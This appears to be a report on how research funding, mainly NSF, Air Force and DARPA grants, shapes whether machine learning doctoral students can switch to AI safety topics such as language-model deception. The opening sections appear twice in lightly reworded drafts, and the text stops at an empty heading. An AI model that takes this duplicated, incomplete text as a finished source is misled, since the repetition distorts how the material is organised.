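# How research funding shapes what machine learning doctoral students work on, and whether they can take up AI safety

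## How machine learning doctorates are paid for and what topic lock-in means

A machine learning doctorate in the United States usually takes five years or more, and during that time someone has to pay the student's tuition and a stipend to live on. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the US National Science Foundation, counted 20,604 full-time doctoral students in computer and information sciences in the fall of 2024. About one in ten relied mainly on savings, family or loans, according to NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*. For most of the others, the main funder was a university or an outside sponsor such as a government agency or a company.

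These payers differ widely in how much they care what the student works on. An agency that funds a project on medical imaging expects results on medical imaging, and the student paid from that project does much of the work. A student may discover AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, only after starting a doctorate on something else. Whether that student can switch depends on the kind of funding, the advisor (the professor who supervises the student), and how many years into the doctorate the student is.

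### Forms of support

A research assistantship pays a doctoral student to work on a project, usually with money the advisor raised for it. Typically, the advisor writes a proposal that describes the work and budgets for a student's stipend and tuition. If the sponsor agrees, the university receives the money, and the advisor, as the award's "principal investigator", uses it to hire a student. This form of support matters most for the choice of topic because the paid research often becomes the student's dissertation as well.

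A teaching assistantship pays a student to grade, run laboratory sessions and lead discussion groups. These duties are unrelated to the student's own research, so a department that pays this way has no particular reason to care about the topic. The teaching work does leave the student less time for research.

A fellowship is money awarded to a named student for study and research, with no work owed in return. *Graduate Education Funding*, a guide from the Association of American Universities, describes individual fellowships as portable, meaning the student can use one at any school. Terms vary, and some fellowships restrict the student's field. With a traineeship, the sponsor gives a block grant to a department or an interdisciplinary group, which picks the students. Sponsors use traineeships partly to build up new fields, so a trainee may be tied to a field but not to any one professor's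 project.

A student's type of support, such as a research assistantship or fellowship, does not by itself show who pays for it. In 2019, according to NCSES's *Education, Training, and Academic R&D*, federal research grants covered nearly half of research assistantships in science and engineering, while universities paid for most teaching assistantships and fellowships. Among full-time doctoral students in computing that year, about 53% relied mainly on their university, 28% on the federal government and 7% on other American sources, including companies and nonprofits. These figures are consistent with universities funding many research assistantships themselves, although AAU describes the research assistantship simply as part of a professor's grant. A student on a university-funded assistantship may have no obligations to an outside sponsor.

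In 2019, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense supported about three quarters of the computing graduate students whose main support was federal. The National Science Foundation supported 2,776 and the Department of Defense 1,097, out of roughly 5,100 students, including master's students. The federal total had grown to 6,488 by fall 2024, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*.

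### How many students have each kind

The best figures on how students are funded over a whole doctorate come from graduates. NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates* is an annual census of people who receive a research doctorate from an American university. The 2024 round covered those who graduated between July 2023 and June 2024, and 91.5% of the 58,131 graduates completed it. Respondents reported their primary source of financial support during graduate school. The table, from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, shows the answers of the 2,217 graduates in computer and information sciences who reported one.

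| Primary source of support, 2024 (percent) | All | Citizens and permanent residents | Temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantships or traineeships | 57.7 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Teaching assistantships | 15.9 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| Fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants | 14.9 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| Own resources | 7.5 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Employer or other sources | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

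Students on temporary visas, who are about three in five of the graduates in the table, rely much more on assistantships than other students do. This is probably partly because some of the large national fellowships accept only citizens and permanent residents. Fellowships, the funding with the fewest conditions, are therefore scarcest among the students who make up most of the field. Citizens and permanent residents are far more likely to pay their own way or have an employer pay.

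NCSES has since released its 2025 survey data. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Vast Racial Differences in the Financing of Doctoral Education* (2026) reports that, in the 2025 data, 31.5% of white graduates and 16.3% of Black graduates were funded mainly by research assistantships. The 2024 figures were 30.4% and 16.8%. These figures cover all fields, not just computing, but they changed so little that the 2024 shares for computing are unlikely to be far out of date.

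A bigger limitation is that NCSES publishes the support figures only for computing as a whole, of which machine learning is one part. In its separate census of enrolled students, the *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026), the narrowest relevant category combines artificial intelligence with informatics and other computing topics. Some machine learning students also work in statistics or engineering departments, where the pattern can be very different. Among the 2024 graduates, 63.1% of those in mathematics and statistics relied mainly on teaching for support, while 60.6% of those in engineering relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships.

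The top row of the table is also a mixture. Besides research assistantships and traineeships, NCSES puts other assistantships, internships and clinical residencies into it. I would not expect this to distort the computing figure much, because

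## How machine learning doctorates are paid for and what topic lock-in means

A doctorate in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, usually takes five years or more in the United States. During that time, someone has to pay the student's tuition and a stipend, the regular payment that the student lives on. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, counted 20,604 full-time doctoral students in computer and information sciences in the fall of 2024. NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students* shows that about one in ten relied mainly on savings, family or loans. For most of the others, the main payer was a university or an outside sponsor such as a government agency or a company.

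Some of these payers care a great deal about what the student works on, and others hardly at all. An agency that funds a medical imaging project expects results on medical imaging, and the student whose stipend comes from that project does much of the work. A student may discover AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, only after starting a doctorate on something else. Whether that student can then switch depends on the type of funding, the advisor who supervises the doctorate, and how many years into it the student is.

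### Forms of support

A research assistantship pays a doctoral student to work on a project, usually with money the advisor raised for it. Typically the advisor writes a proposal that describes the work and includes a budget for a student's stipend and tuition. If the sponsor agrees, the money goes to the university, and the advisor, now the award's "principal investigator", uses it to hire a student. This form of support matters most for the choice of topic because the student's paid research often becomes their dissertation.

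A teaching assistantship pays a student to grade, run laboratory sessions and lead discussion groups. These duties have little to do with the student's research, so a department that pays this way has no particular stake in the topic. But the work leaves the student less time for research.

A fellowship gives a named student money for study and research and requires no work in return. The Association of American Universities' guide *Graduate Education Funding* describes individual fellowships as portable, meaning the student can use one at any school. Some fellowships restrict the student's field. With a traineeship, the sponsor gives a block grant to a department or an interdisciplinary group, which picks the students. Departments can use these grants to build programs in new fields, so a trainee may be tied to a field but not to any one professor's project.

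Research assistantships, teaching assistantships and fellowships can each be paid for by different sources. In 2019, according to NCSES's *Education, Training, and Academic R&D*, federal research grants covered nearly half of research assistantships in science and engineering, while universities paid for most teaching assistantships and fellowships. Among full-time doctoral students in computing that year, about 53% relied mainly on their university, 28% on the federal government and 7% on other American sources, including companies and nonprofits. These figures are consistent with universities funding many research assistantships themselves, although AAU describes the research assistantship simply as part of a professor's grant. Students in university-funded assistantships may have no obligations to an outside sponsor.

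In 2019, about 5,100 computing students, including master's students, had federal funding as their main support. The National Science Foundation supported 2,776 of them and the Department of Defense 1,097, together about three quarters. The federal total had grown to 6,488 by the fall of 2024, according to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*.

### How many students have each kind

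The best figures on funding over a whole doctorate come from NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, an annual census of people who receive a research doctorate from an American university. The 2024 round covered the 58,131 people who graduated between July 2023 and June 2024, and 91.5% of them completed it. Respondents reported their primary source of financial support during graduate school. The table gives the answers of the 2,217 graduates in computer and information sciences who reported one, from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*.

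| Primary source of support, 2024 (percent) | All | Citizens and permanent residents | Temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantships or traineeships | 57.7 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Teaching assistantships | 15.9 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| Fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants | 14.9 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| Own resources | 7.5 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Employer or other sources | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

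Students on temporary visas make up about three in five of the graduates in the table. They rely much more on assistantships and less on fellowships than other students do, probably in part because some of the large national fellowships accept only citizens and permanent residents. Citizens and permanent residents are far more likely to pay for their own doctorates.

NCSES has since released the 2025 round. *Vast Racial Differences in the Financing of Doctoral Education* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026) reports that round's research assistantship shares across all fields as 31.5% for white graduates and 16.3% for Black graduates, compared with 30.4% and 16.8% in 2024. These figures are not specific to computing, but they changed so little that the 2024 shares for computing are unlikely to be far out of date.

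More importantly, the support figures cover all of computing, not just machine learning. The closest category in NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026), a separate census of enrolled students, combines artificial intelligence with informatics and other computing topics. Some machine learning students also work in statistics or engineering departments, where funding can be very different. Among 2024 graduates, 63.1% of those in mathematics and statistics were supported mainly by teaching, while 60.6% of those in engineering were supported mainly by research assistantships or traineeships.

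The top row of the table also combines several kinds of support, because NCSES groups research assistantships and traineeships with other assistantships, internships and clinical residencies. This probably inflates the computing figure only a little. Hardly any computing graduates ever held a traineeship, and although many did internships, a summer internship rarely pays for most of a doctorate.

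The share supported mainly by research assistantships is lower in enrollment data. On the form for NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering*, universities report each full-time student's largest source of support in the fall, counting both stipends and tuition waivers. In fall 2024, research assistantships were the main support of 44.1% of doctoral students in computing, the same share as in 2019. Teaching assistantships supported 25.7%, fellowships 12.5% and traineeships 1.5%. The enrollment figure for research assistantships is plausibly lower because graduates report on a whole degree, whereas the fall count includes first-year students who are still teaching and people who will leave without finishing. Research assistantships are clearly the most common main source of support, but they are the main support of a majority only among those who graduate.

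Graduates also don't always know who funded them. *Appendix A. Technical Notes*, an older document on the doctorate survey, describes a 1994 study in which the National Research Council matched graduates' answers with the records of the organizations that had paid them. The graduates could identify the type of support reasonably well, but not necessarily its source. A student may know that the advisor has a grant without knowing who funds it or what the advisor promised to get it.

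Most students are funded in several ways during their doctorate. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' sources of financial support*, which counts every source a graduate ever held, 85.1% of computing graduates had been research assistants, 77.0% had been teaching assistants, 57.0% had held a fellowship or scholarship, 41.6% had held an internship and 0.8% had held a traineeship. Since 85.1 and 57.0 add up to 142.1, at least 42% must have held both a research assistantship and a fellowship or scholarship at some point.

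Far more graduates had a fellowship at some time (57.0%) than relied mainly on fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants (14.9%). The larger figure overstates how free students are to choose their topics, because it counts a small scholarship the same as a multi-year award and includes fellowships that ran out after the first year, which are no help to someone who wants to change topic in the third.

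### Topic lock-in

Topic lock-in means that a student cannot move to another research question without losing pay, supervision or a large part of the time left in the doctorate. A student whose stipend would continue but whose advisor would stop supervising is locked in. So is a student who would keep both stipend and advisor but would need two of the three remaining years to learn a new field. There is no exact point at which the lost time becomes "large". A student who enjoys the assigned topic may be locked in without noticing.

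The obstacles are either formal or practical limits. Formal limits on topic are written into an award, a contract or a job description. The most common is an award's scope, meaning the aims and work it was made to support. Practical limits are not imposed by any rule, and include an advisor's expertise, a sponsor's deadline and time already spent.

One way to tell formal lock-in from practical lock-in is to imagine that the sponsor agrees to any topic the student likes. The lock-in is formal if the student could then switch, and practical if they still could not, because nobody in the group understands the new subject or because a half-finished paper is all they have to show for two years. The distinction also affects whom the student should ask, since a sponsor can waive its own conditions but cannot supply an advisor with experience in another area.

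Tying a student's funding to a topic also has a benefit. AAU lists the advisor's "focused interest" in the student's research as an advantage of research assistantships, along with supplies and equipment. AAU represents research universities, which receive the grants that fund these positions, but its argument is sound within limits. An advisor who needs a student's results has a reason to read drafts and debug experiments. A student with independent money and an unrelated topic has to attract that attention some other way, and may not get it.

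### When lock-in takes hold

Lock-in can start when a student chooses an advisor, before any research begins. *Inequities and misaligned expectations in PhD students' search for a research group* (Verostek, Miller and Zwickl, 2023) describes a physics student, given the pseudonym Brianna, who arrived at her university hoping to do astrophysics. The department had four astrophysicists. One had taken on another student the day before she asked. Another kept her waiting from June until September before telling her he had no funding, and the remaining two had none either. She finally joined the group of a professor who had taught her electromagnetism. He warned her that she might have to keep teaching for a while, and found her a project with some connection to astrophysics.

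In a study by Verostek and colleagues, a student called Brianna could not pursue astrophysics because the groups that did it had run out of money, though no rule barred her. Another student, Alex, won a graduate fellowship and stopped worrying about funding, but he also had good contacts and had started looking a year before he enrolled. Neither was in machine learning. The researchers picked these two from more than 40 interviews because their experiences differed so much. Their accounts therefore illustrate how funding can decide a student's topic, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

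The number of first-time, full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell 9.9% between 2024 and 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), although total doctoral enrollment held steady. Enrollment counts can't establish the cause, but if professors have less money to hire students, more applicants will get the same answer as Brianna.

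An advisor can narrow a student's choice of topic further by assigning a project. Formal limits usually enter at this stage, because the professor may have set an award's scope in a proposal before the student arrived. A professor with several awards, or with money that carries no promised results, can offer a new student more choice than a professor with a single award. Two students in the same department with the same job title can therefore have quite different amounts of freedom.

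Changing direction becomes harder later in the doctorate. The easiest change is one that the advisor can describe as part of the existing project. Failing that, the advisor might move the student to another award, or the student might win a fellowship or find a different advisor. The student could also teach, which pays the stipend whatever the research topic, and most computing graduates do some teaching anyway. But teaching takes time from a student who has a new subject to learn, and the student still needs someone to supervise the new topic. Funding figures alone cannot show how much of the pressure at each stage comes from the sponsor and how much from the advisor's own interests.

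### A safety problem and a student who wants one

A safety problem is a research question about keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. One example is whether a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, deceives its users. Another is how to keep an AI agent that can send email and spend money from taking actions its owner has forbidden.

Research on the robustness of image classifiers is a borderline case of AI safety. A robust classifier keeps labeling images correctly when they are blurry or when someone has altered them to fool it. A car that misreads a stop sign can kill people, which is a good reason to call this safety research. But much of the work aims at better scores on standard tests, and engineers would want it for commercial reasons even if nobody worried about serious harm. Funders define safety research differently, so the same proposal may count as safety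 work for one funder and not for another.

Suppose a student is in the second year of a machine learning doctorate. Her stipend is for making image classifiers fast enough to run on a phone or a small camera. She has come to think it matters more whether language models deceive their users, and she wants to study that instead. But she has already chosen an advisor, who knows computer vision and has never published on language models, and she has half finished a paper on her current project.

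She is in a better position than she would be two years later. Her programming and statistical training carry over, she has not committed to a dissertation topic, and she has at least three years left. But she lacks a supervisor who knows the new area and, depending on who pays her, permission to work on it. She could also move partway toward the new area by testing whether the shortcuts that make a classifier faster also make it easier to fool. Her advisor could supervise that, and a sponsor might well accept it as part of the project. Some people would call it safety research, but it would not show whether language models deceive anyone.

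## A research assistant on a National Science Foundation grant

The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports some computing graduate students through fellowships and many others as research assistants on grants that their advisors won for particular projects. These grants are subject to NSF's proposal and award guide and to 2 CFR 200, the regulation that every university must follow when managing and spending federal grants. Under these rules, a project's purpose cannot change without NSF's agreement, but the advisor can decide most other things alone.

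### From the call to the final report

A grant starts with a call, in which NSF describes the research it wants to fund. Some calls are open to almost any question in a field, while others are quite specific. In August 2026 NSF released 12 new calls, together worth over $1.5 billion. The advisor answers a call with a proposal that sets out objectives, methods and a budget. The budget usually includes money for a student without naming one, because the advisor may not have hired anyone yet.

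Reviewers then judge the proposal. Since December 2025, NSF has required only two reviewers, one of whom can be on its staff (*Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, 2025). If the proposal succeeds, NSF awards the grant to the university.

Each year the advisor reports to NSF on the project's results, publications and participants, and on any changes or problems. NSF's *Award Administration*, a chapter of the award guide, also requires an "individual development plan" for every student who receives at least a month's pay from the grant in a year. The plan covers the student's educational and career goals and must be updated annually, which gives the student a regular chance to bring up a new topic, though not a right to one.

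When the grant ends, the advisor files a short summary for the public and a final report, which indicates that the planned work is complete. NSF holds up the advisor's other pending proposals if the final report is late, but has no comparable penalty for disappointing results. Still, an advisor whose only student has drifted away from the project will have little to report, and will need results when asking for more money.

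An advisor can usually extend a grant once, by up to 12 months, if the scope stays the same and no money is added. More money requires a renewal. According to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026), competitive renewals go through full peer review, just as new awards do. An advisor can therefore write a safety problem into the next proposal without asking NSF to amend the current award, but the new money may come too late for the student. If the grant has two years left, a second-year student will be in her fourth year before the money arrives, which is late to begin a new subject.

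### What the advisor may change

The federal regulation *Revision of budget and program plans* (eCFR) requires a university to get written approval from the funding agency before it changes a project's scope or objective, even if the budget stays the same. At NSF, an official authorized to sign for the university submits the request, and a grants officer amends the award if NSF agrees. The agency should answer within 30 days or give a date for its decision. The procedure is not very burdensome, but it is unclear how often NSF agrees.

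Advisors have more freedom over methods. Under NSF's guide, they "should feel free to pursue interesting and important leads" that come up during the research, and they may adopt a different approach if it looks more promising. The table lists the changes that matter most to a student.

| Change | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| New objective or scope | NSF's written approval in advance |
| New method, or a promising lead | No approval, but notice to NSF if the change in method is significant |
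| Adding a student with money already in the grant | No approval, but a mentoring plan if the proposal had none |
| Advisor spends at least 25% less time on the project | NSF's approval |
| One extension of up to 12 months, with the same scope and no new money | Notice to NSF |

Neither the guide nor the regulation clearly distinguishes an interesting lead from a new objective. In practice, the advisor makes the first judgment and can ask the grant's NSF program officer when in doubt.

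Suppose NSF pays the second-year student working on faster image classifiers. She could test whether the shortcuts that speed up a classifier also make it easier to fool, and this would count as following a lead because it concerns the same classifiers. Studying whether language models deceive their users would be a new objective on any reasonable reading, so the university would need NSF's approval.

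A harder case is a student who wants to study whether the same shortcuts make a language model more willing to help with dangerous requests. This project would probably fall within a grant for "efficient neural networks" but outside one for "efficient image recognition on mobile devices". A few words in a proposal that the advisor wrote years earlier can therefore determine whether the student needs NSF's permission to work on a safety problem. Advisors can leave room for their students by writing broad objectives, although reviewers may find a broad proposal vague.

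The advisor can also change who works on the project. NSF's approval rules for staff cover the principal investigator and any co-investigators, and the federal regulation covers key personnel whom the award identifies by name or position. A research assistant is rarely one of them. So a student who wants to leave a grant usually does not need NSF's permission, but she does need another source of pay and an advisor willing to let her go.

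### Why the student's pay is tied to the project

Even if NSF had no objection to a student's new topic, the grant might not be able to pay for it. Under eCFR's *Cost Principles*, a university may charge a student's pay and tuition to a research grant only if the student does work necessary to that grant and the pay explicitly depends on doing that work. These principles do not apply to federal fellowships and traineeships, which is one reason those awards leave students freer to choose their topics.

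An advisor therefore cannot pay a student from the classifier grant while she works full time on deception in language models. If the agency later finds that this broke the rules, the university has to refund the money with interest, so administrators have a reason to care what a student works on even if the research doesn't interest them.

Under eCFR's *Compensation—personal services*, pay records must accurately reflect the work, and the original budget alone is not enough evidence. But the regulation does not require a precise breakdown, because teaching and research overlap at universities. It also allows fluctuations of a month or two if the division of pay is reasonable over a longer period. Writing papers and attending relevant seminars and conferences can count as work on the grant. A student could probably spend a few weeks reading about AI safety or running a small side experiment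 without causing an accounting problem, but a year would be much harder to defend.

If the advisor has a second source of money, the university can also split the student's pay between two projects in proportion to how much her work benefits each. She might spend half her time on the classifier grant and half on a safety problem funded by an unrestricted company gift. A research assistantship is often a half-time job on paper, and the regulation does not restrict what a student reads or studies in her unpaid hours. But most students need those hours to finish a dissertation, which is usually on the grant's topic.

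### Grants that tie students to safety

The same rules can also keep a student on safety research. In 2023 NSF opened a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety work, and the Good Ventures foundation. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or a medical device. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the program had $20 million to award over two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. At $10 million a year, the program equaled about a tenth of one percent of NSF's budget.

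The call was fairly strict about what counted as safety. Applicants had to state precisely what it would mean for their system to be safe, then provide mathematical or experimental evidence that it met that standard. NSF welcomed work on robustness, rare but extreme events, monitoring systems for unexpected behavior, and inspecting the internal logic of trained models. It ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, and projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate.

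Under that last exclusion, a student who wanted image classifiers to cope with blur or bad weather could still fit the program, but one who wanted them to resist deliberately altered images would have had trouble. It is less clear whether research on deception by language models would have fit. The call listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures the program was meant to prevent, which could well include deception. But an exploratory study of when models deceive people would not have met the requirement for rigorous evidence that a particular system is safe.

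In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Researchers at Princeton planned a monitor that would watch a robot's actions and intervene when necessary. A University of Virginia team proposed to test self-driving software with rare but realistic accident scenarios. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to develop methods for detecting data unlike a system's training data. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and the University of Illinois. Most of the rest dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A student who wanted to study chatbots would therefore have had few of these grants to choose from.

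One award shows how narrow even a safety grant can be. GrantEngine, a website that reposts NSF award data, lists an award of up to $400,000, running until July 2027, that NSF and Open Philanthropy funded together. Its abstract describes tests on F1Tenth, a set of small self-driving cars with a simulator. The researchers plan to create realistic driving scenarios and use them to evaluate how reliable their methods and tools are, and how well they scale. Suppose three students on this grant each have a safety problem in mind:

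- **Can the car notice unfamiliar conditions, such as strong glare, and slow down?** This is very likely within scope. It uses the same cars and directly concerns their reliability, so the advisor could treat it as a lead.
- **Can a sticker on a stop sign fool the car's camera?** This is doubtful. The subject is close to the abstract, but the award appears to come from the program that excluded security against adversaries. The advisor should ask the program officer first.
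- **Do chatbots deceive their users?** This is out of scope. The work would contribute nothing to the driving project, so the grant could not pay the student for it either.

The third student might be able to combine the two subjects. If a language model planned the car's route, she could test whether the reasons it gave matched what it did. An advisor could plausibly defend that as a lead, and it is much closer to what she wants to study, though it may not be the best experiment for learning about deception.

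The program no longer creates new positions. Its last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF now lists it as "archived" on its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page. Given the length of the awards, the last projects should finish in about 2027 or 2028, unless they are extended. A student starting a doctorate now could join one only for its final years.

### Fewer new grants since 2025

The grant-writing software company Granted reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, terminated 1,752 active NSF grants worth $1.4 billion in April and May 2025. When NSF terminates a grant, the assistantships it funds end early unless the university or the advisor finds other money.

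The number of new grants then fell. In April 2026, APS News reported that awards were running behind in all of NSF's directorates, which would include the one for computing. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Nature*, put the likely total for the fiscal year at about 6,100 new awards, 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average and the lowest in more than 40 years. Nine days before the fiscal year ended on September 30, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the agency was still over a billion dollars behind on grants.

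Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 after rejecting a request for $3.9 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics, so the agency's budget had not fallen by anything like 46%. But NSF put about $1 billion into a central account that its core grant programs could not use. An NSF employee told *Nature* that most of this was for a new set of "Grand Research Challenges" in areas such as advanced materials and AI, so some of it may eventually reach machine learning groups.

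The other main cause is that NSF now pays for most new grants up front instead of in yearly installments. Suppose a program has $3.6 million a year and makes 12 new three-year grants each year, each costing $100,000 a year. If it starts paying for new grants up front, each one takes $300,000 from that year's budget, while the 24 grants from the previous two years still cost $2.4 million. That leaves $1.2 million, enough for four new grants. The following year the program can afford eight, and after that 12 again. The number of new grants recovers, but the program has made 12 fewer than it otherwise would have, a year's worth.

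NSF has also been paying off some older grants early, which makes the initial drop steeper. But Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks changes in federal research funding, points out that NSF has long paid for most of its grants up front, so the change affects only the rest. Students on a fully paid grant also benefit, since their pay no longer depends on the next year's budget.

These figures count awards, and the number of assistantships has probably fallen by less. An NSF spokesperson said the agency was focusing on larger and longer awards, which can each support more students or support them for longer. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* reported that the agency supported 41,500 graduate students in 2024, and estimated that the proposed budget, which Congress later rejected, would have supported 12,400.

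The administration has asked for a similar cut in 2027. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports the administration's estimate that NSF would fund 8% of proposals, down from 19%. The request prioritizes AI, among other fields, but would still shrink NSF's AI budget. A temporary law keeps NSF at its 2026 funding level through December 11, 2026.

NSF's restructuring may matter as much as the amount of money. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a memo from the agency's acting head, describes a plan to merge calls for proposals and let more researchers request awards of five years or longer. A five-year grant could give a student security by paying for nearly all of a doctorate. But the student might never reach a renewal, which is the easiest time to change the project's purpose. Some of the new funding will let researchers choose their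 own questions, and some will pay only for progress toward goals that NSF sets. Stone promises that NSF will specify "the objective, never the method". The existing rules on changing a grant work in roughly the same way.

Larger exploratory grants from NSF could help students who want to try a safety problem. NSF has raised the limit on these grants, known as EAGER awards, from $300,000 to $400,000 over up to two years. Stone also plans more short grants with brief applications and quick decisions. An advisor who is curious about AI safety but has no results in it yet could apply for one of these more easily than for a standard grant.

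The rules may change soon. In May 2026, the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed to rewrite parts of 2 CFR 200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The University of Michigan reports that the proposal would have senior political appointees review discretionary awards before agencies issue them, and would give agencies more freedom to terminate grants. Congress has blocked the proposal until at least December 11. NSF has separately drafted a replacement for its own guide, with similar language on termination. Granted's *Congress Froze the OMB Grant Rule Until December 11* (2026) notes that most NSF awards incorporate the guide "as amended", so the new version could apply to students on existing grants.

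### Whether scarcity makes switching harder

Scarcity probably makes it harder to switch topics through practical limits rather than tighter rules on topic, although no one seems to have measured this directly. A student who wants to leave a project usually needs her advisor to have or win another grant, and new grants have become scarce. An advisor who is down to one grant also has more reason to keep every student on it, because the next renewal will depend on the results.

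A shortage of funding can also force students to change topics when they don't want to. Suppose NSF terminates the classifier grant, and the advisor has another grant for medical imaging. Under the cost rules, the advisor cannot charge the student's classifier work to the medical grant just because the first grant has ended. To be paid from the medical grant, the student has to do work that benefits that project. She would then have changed topics in the middle of her doctorate, and her new topic would be no closer to AI safety.

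A few students who lose a grant may be offered a teaching assistantship by their department, which would leave them free to choose their research topic. But departments have a limited number of teaching positions, and more students will compete for them when many grants end at once.

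## A research assistant on defense money

The Department of Defense supports more computing graduate students than any other federal agency except NSF. In the fall of 2024, it was the main supporter of 1,236 of the 6,488 who relied mainly on federal money, or 19.1%, according to NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for full-time graduate students*. Among doctoral students alone, it supported 794 of 4,645, or 17.1%, compared with 57.1% for NSF. Most computing doctoral students have no federal funder, so those 794 are about 4% of all computing doctoral students. The department's share was larger in 2003, when it supported 1,381 of 5,360 federally funded computing graduate students, or about 26%, according to *Primary source of support for full-time S&E graduate students*. Its share is still about that high among doctoral students in electrical and computer engineering, where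 some machine learning research takes place.

Defense money reaches professors in two forms. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a research office that gives grants, much like NSF's, for basic research, meaning work that aims at understanding rather than a particular product. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) instead runs programs that last a few years, each with a technical goal that several teams are paid to pursue on a shared schedule. NCSES counts all this money together, so it is unclear how many students work under each arrangement.

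### Basic research grants

AFOSR's *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research*, a June 2026 call for proposals, offers about $200 million. A typical grant pays $100,000 to $300,000 a year for three years, and none can run longer than five. Professors can apply at any time, but AFOSR urges them to first contact the program officer who manages their research area, who can tell them whether an idea is worth a full proposal. These conversations can settle much of a student's topic before the professor has hired anyone.

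The research areas are broad. One covers information, computation and learning, including methods with guaranteed performance on massive datasets. Another covers control theory, the mathematics of steering aircraft and other systems, and includes autonomous systems in adversarial environments. AFOSR warns control theorists that research restricted to an Air Force use may not count as fundamental, so they should mention military applications only as examples or motivation.

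A student on one of these grants mainly has to produce results for an annual report and a final report. AFOSR wants to see substantial progress, but it accepts negative results. Program officers can also request informal updates. Late reports can make a grant holder ineligible for future awards. The grants fall under the same federal regulation as NSF's, so a new objective needs the agency's approval.

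Suppose AFOSR pays the second-year student who makes image classifiers faster. She could probably test whether the faster classifiers are easier to fool, and her advisor could report the results as progress. Studying whether language models deceive their users would be a new objective, and none of AFOSR's computing programs focuses on that. Her advisor could still ask the program officer about it, but would probably need to present it as a more general problem, such as how to check an automated system's reasoning.

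### What a student owes DARPA, and when

In February 2019, DARPA announced *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a program to develop machine learning systems that would keep working when someone deliberately altered their inputs to fool them. Existing defenses tended to work only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable, defenses that worked against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defenses.

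The program was to last four years, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, with higher targets in each phase. DARPA's main score measured how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defense could restore:

(M − P) / (N − P)

Here N is the system's accuracy without an attack, P is its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. For images, the target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. If an attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, a defense had to raise it above 34% in the first phase, 66% in the second and 86% in the third.

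A second score compared the new defense with an existing one. By the last phase, DARPA wanted new defenses for audio and video to restore over 100 times as much accuracy as the existing defense. A defense can hardly restore more accuracy than the attack took away, so a team could meet this target only where the existing defense restored less than about 1% of the loss. The target was probably more an aspiration than a pass mark. DARPA also planned to consider other factors, such as computing costs, when judging whether a team had fallen short.

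The table compares the duties under an AFOSR grant with those of a GARD team that was building defenses.

| When | AFOSR grant | GARD defense team |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | No routine duty | Call with the DARPA program manager and a financial report |
| Every three months | No routine technical report | Technical status report |
| Twice a year | No routine duty | Evaluation meeting, lasting three or four days including travel |
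| Every year | Technical report | Covered by the more frequent reports |
| End of each phase | No phases | Main evaluation, using test scenarios set by a government evaluator |
| During or at the end of the award | Copies of published papers, and a final report | Publications, source code, sample data and test results |

These duties formally belong to the team, but on a university team students usually write much of the code and run most of the experiments. A student who changed topic three months before an evaluation would leave the advisor without the person who knew how the software worked. DARPA also reserved the right to fund projects in increments, with options for more work at the end of a phase. A team with poor results after 12 months could therefore lose the money for the remaining three years, including its students' pay.

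Students on the theory teams had more freedom. Their teams could show progress with publishable papers, though at least one paper in the first phase had to consider the program's test scenarios. Teams building defenses had to work on still images and on either audio or video, using datasets at least as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs.

To avoid conflicts of interest, DARPA would not let an organization that developed theory or defenses also build the testbed. So a student who became more interested in evaluating AI systems than in defending them could use the testbed, but would have had to change universities to join the team building it.

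A student who joined GARD at the start of her second year would have been finishing her fifth when the program ended, so DARPA's schedule could determine nearly all of her research.

### Which safety problems fit

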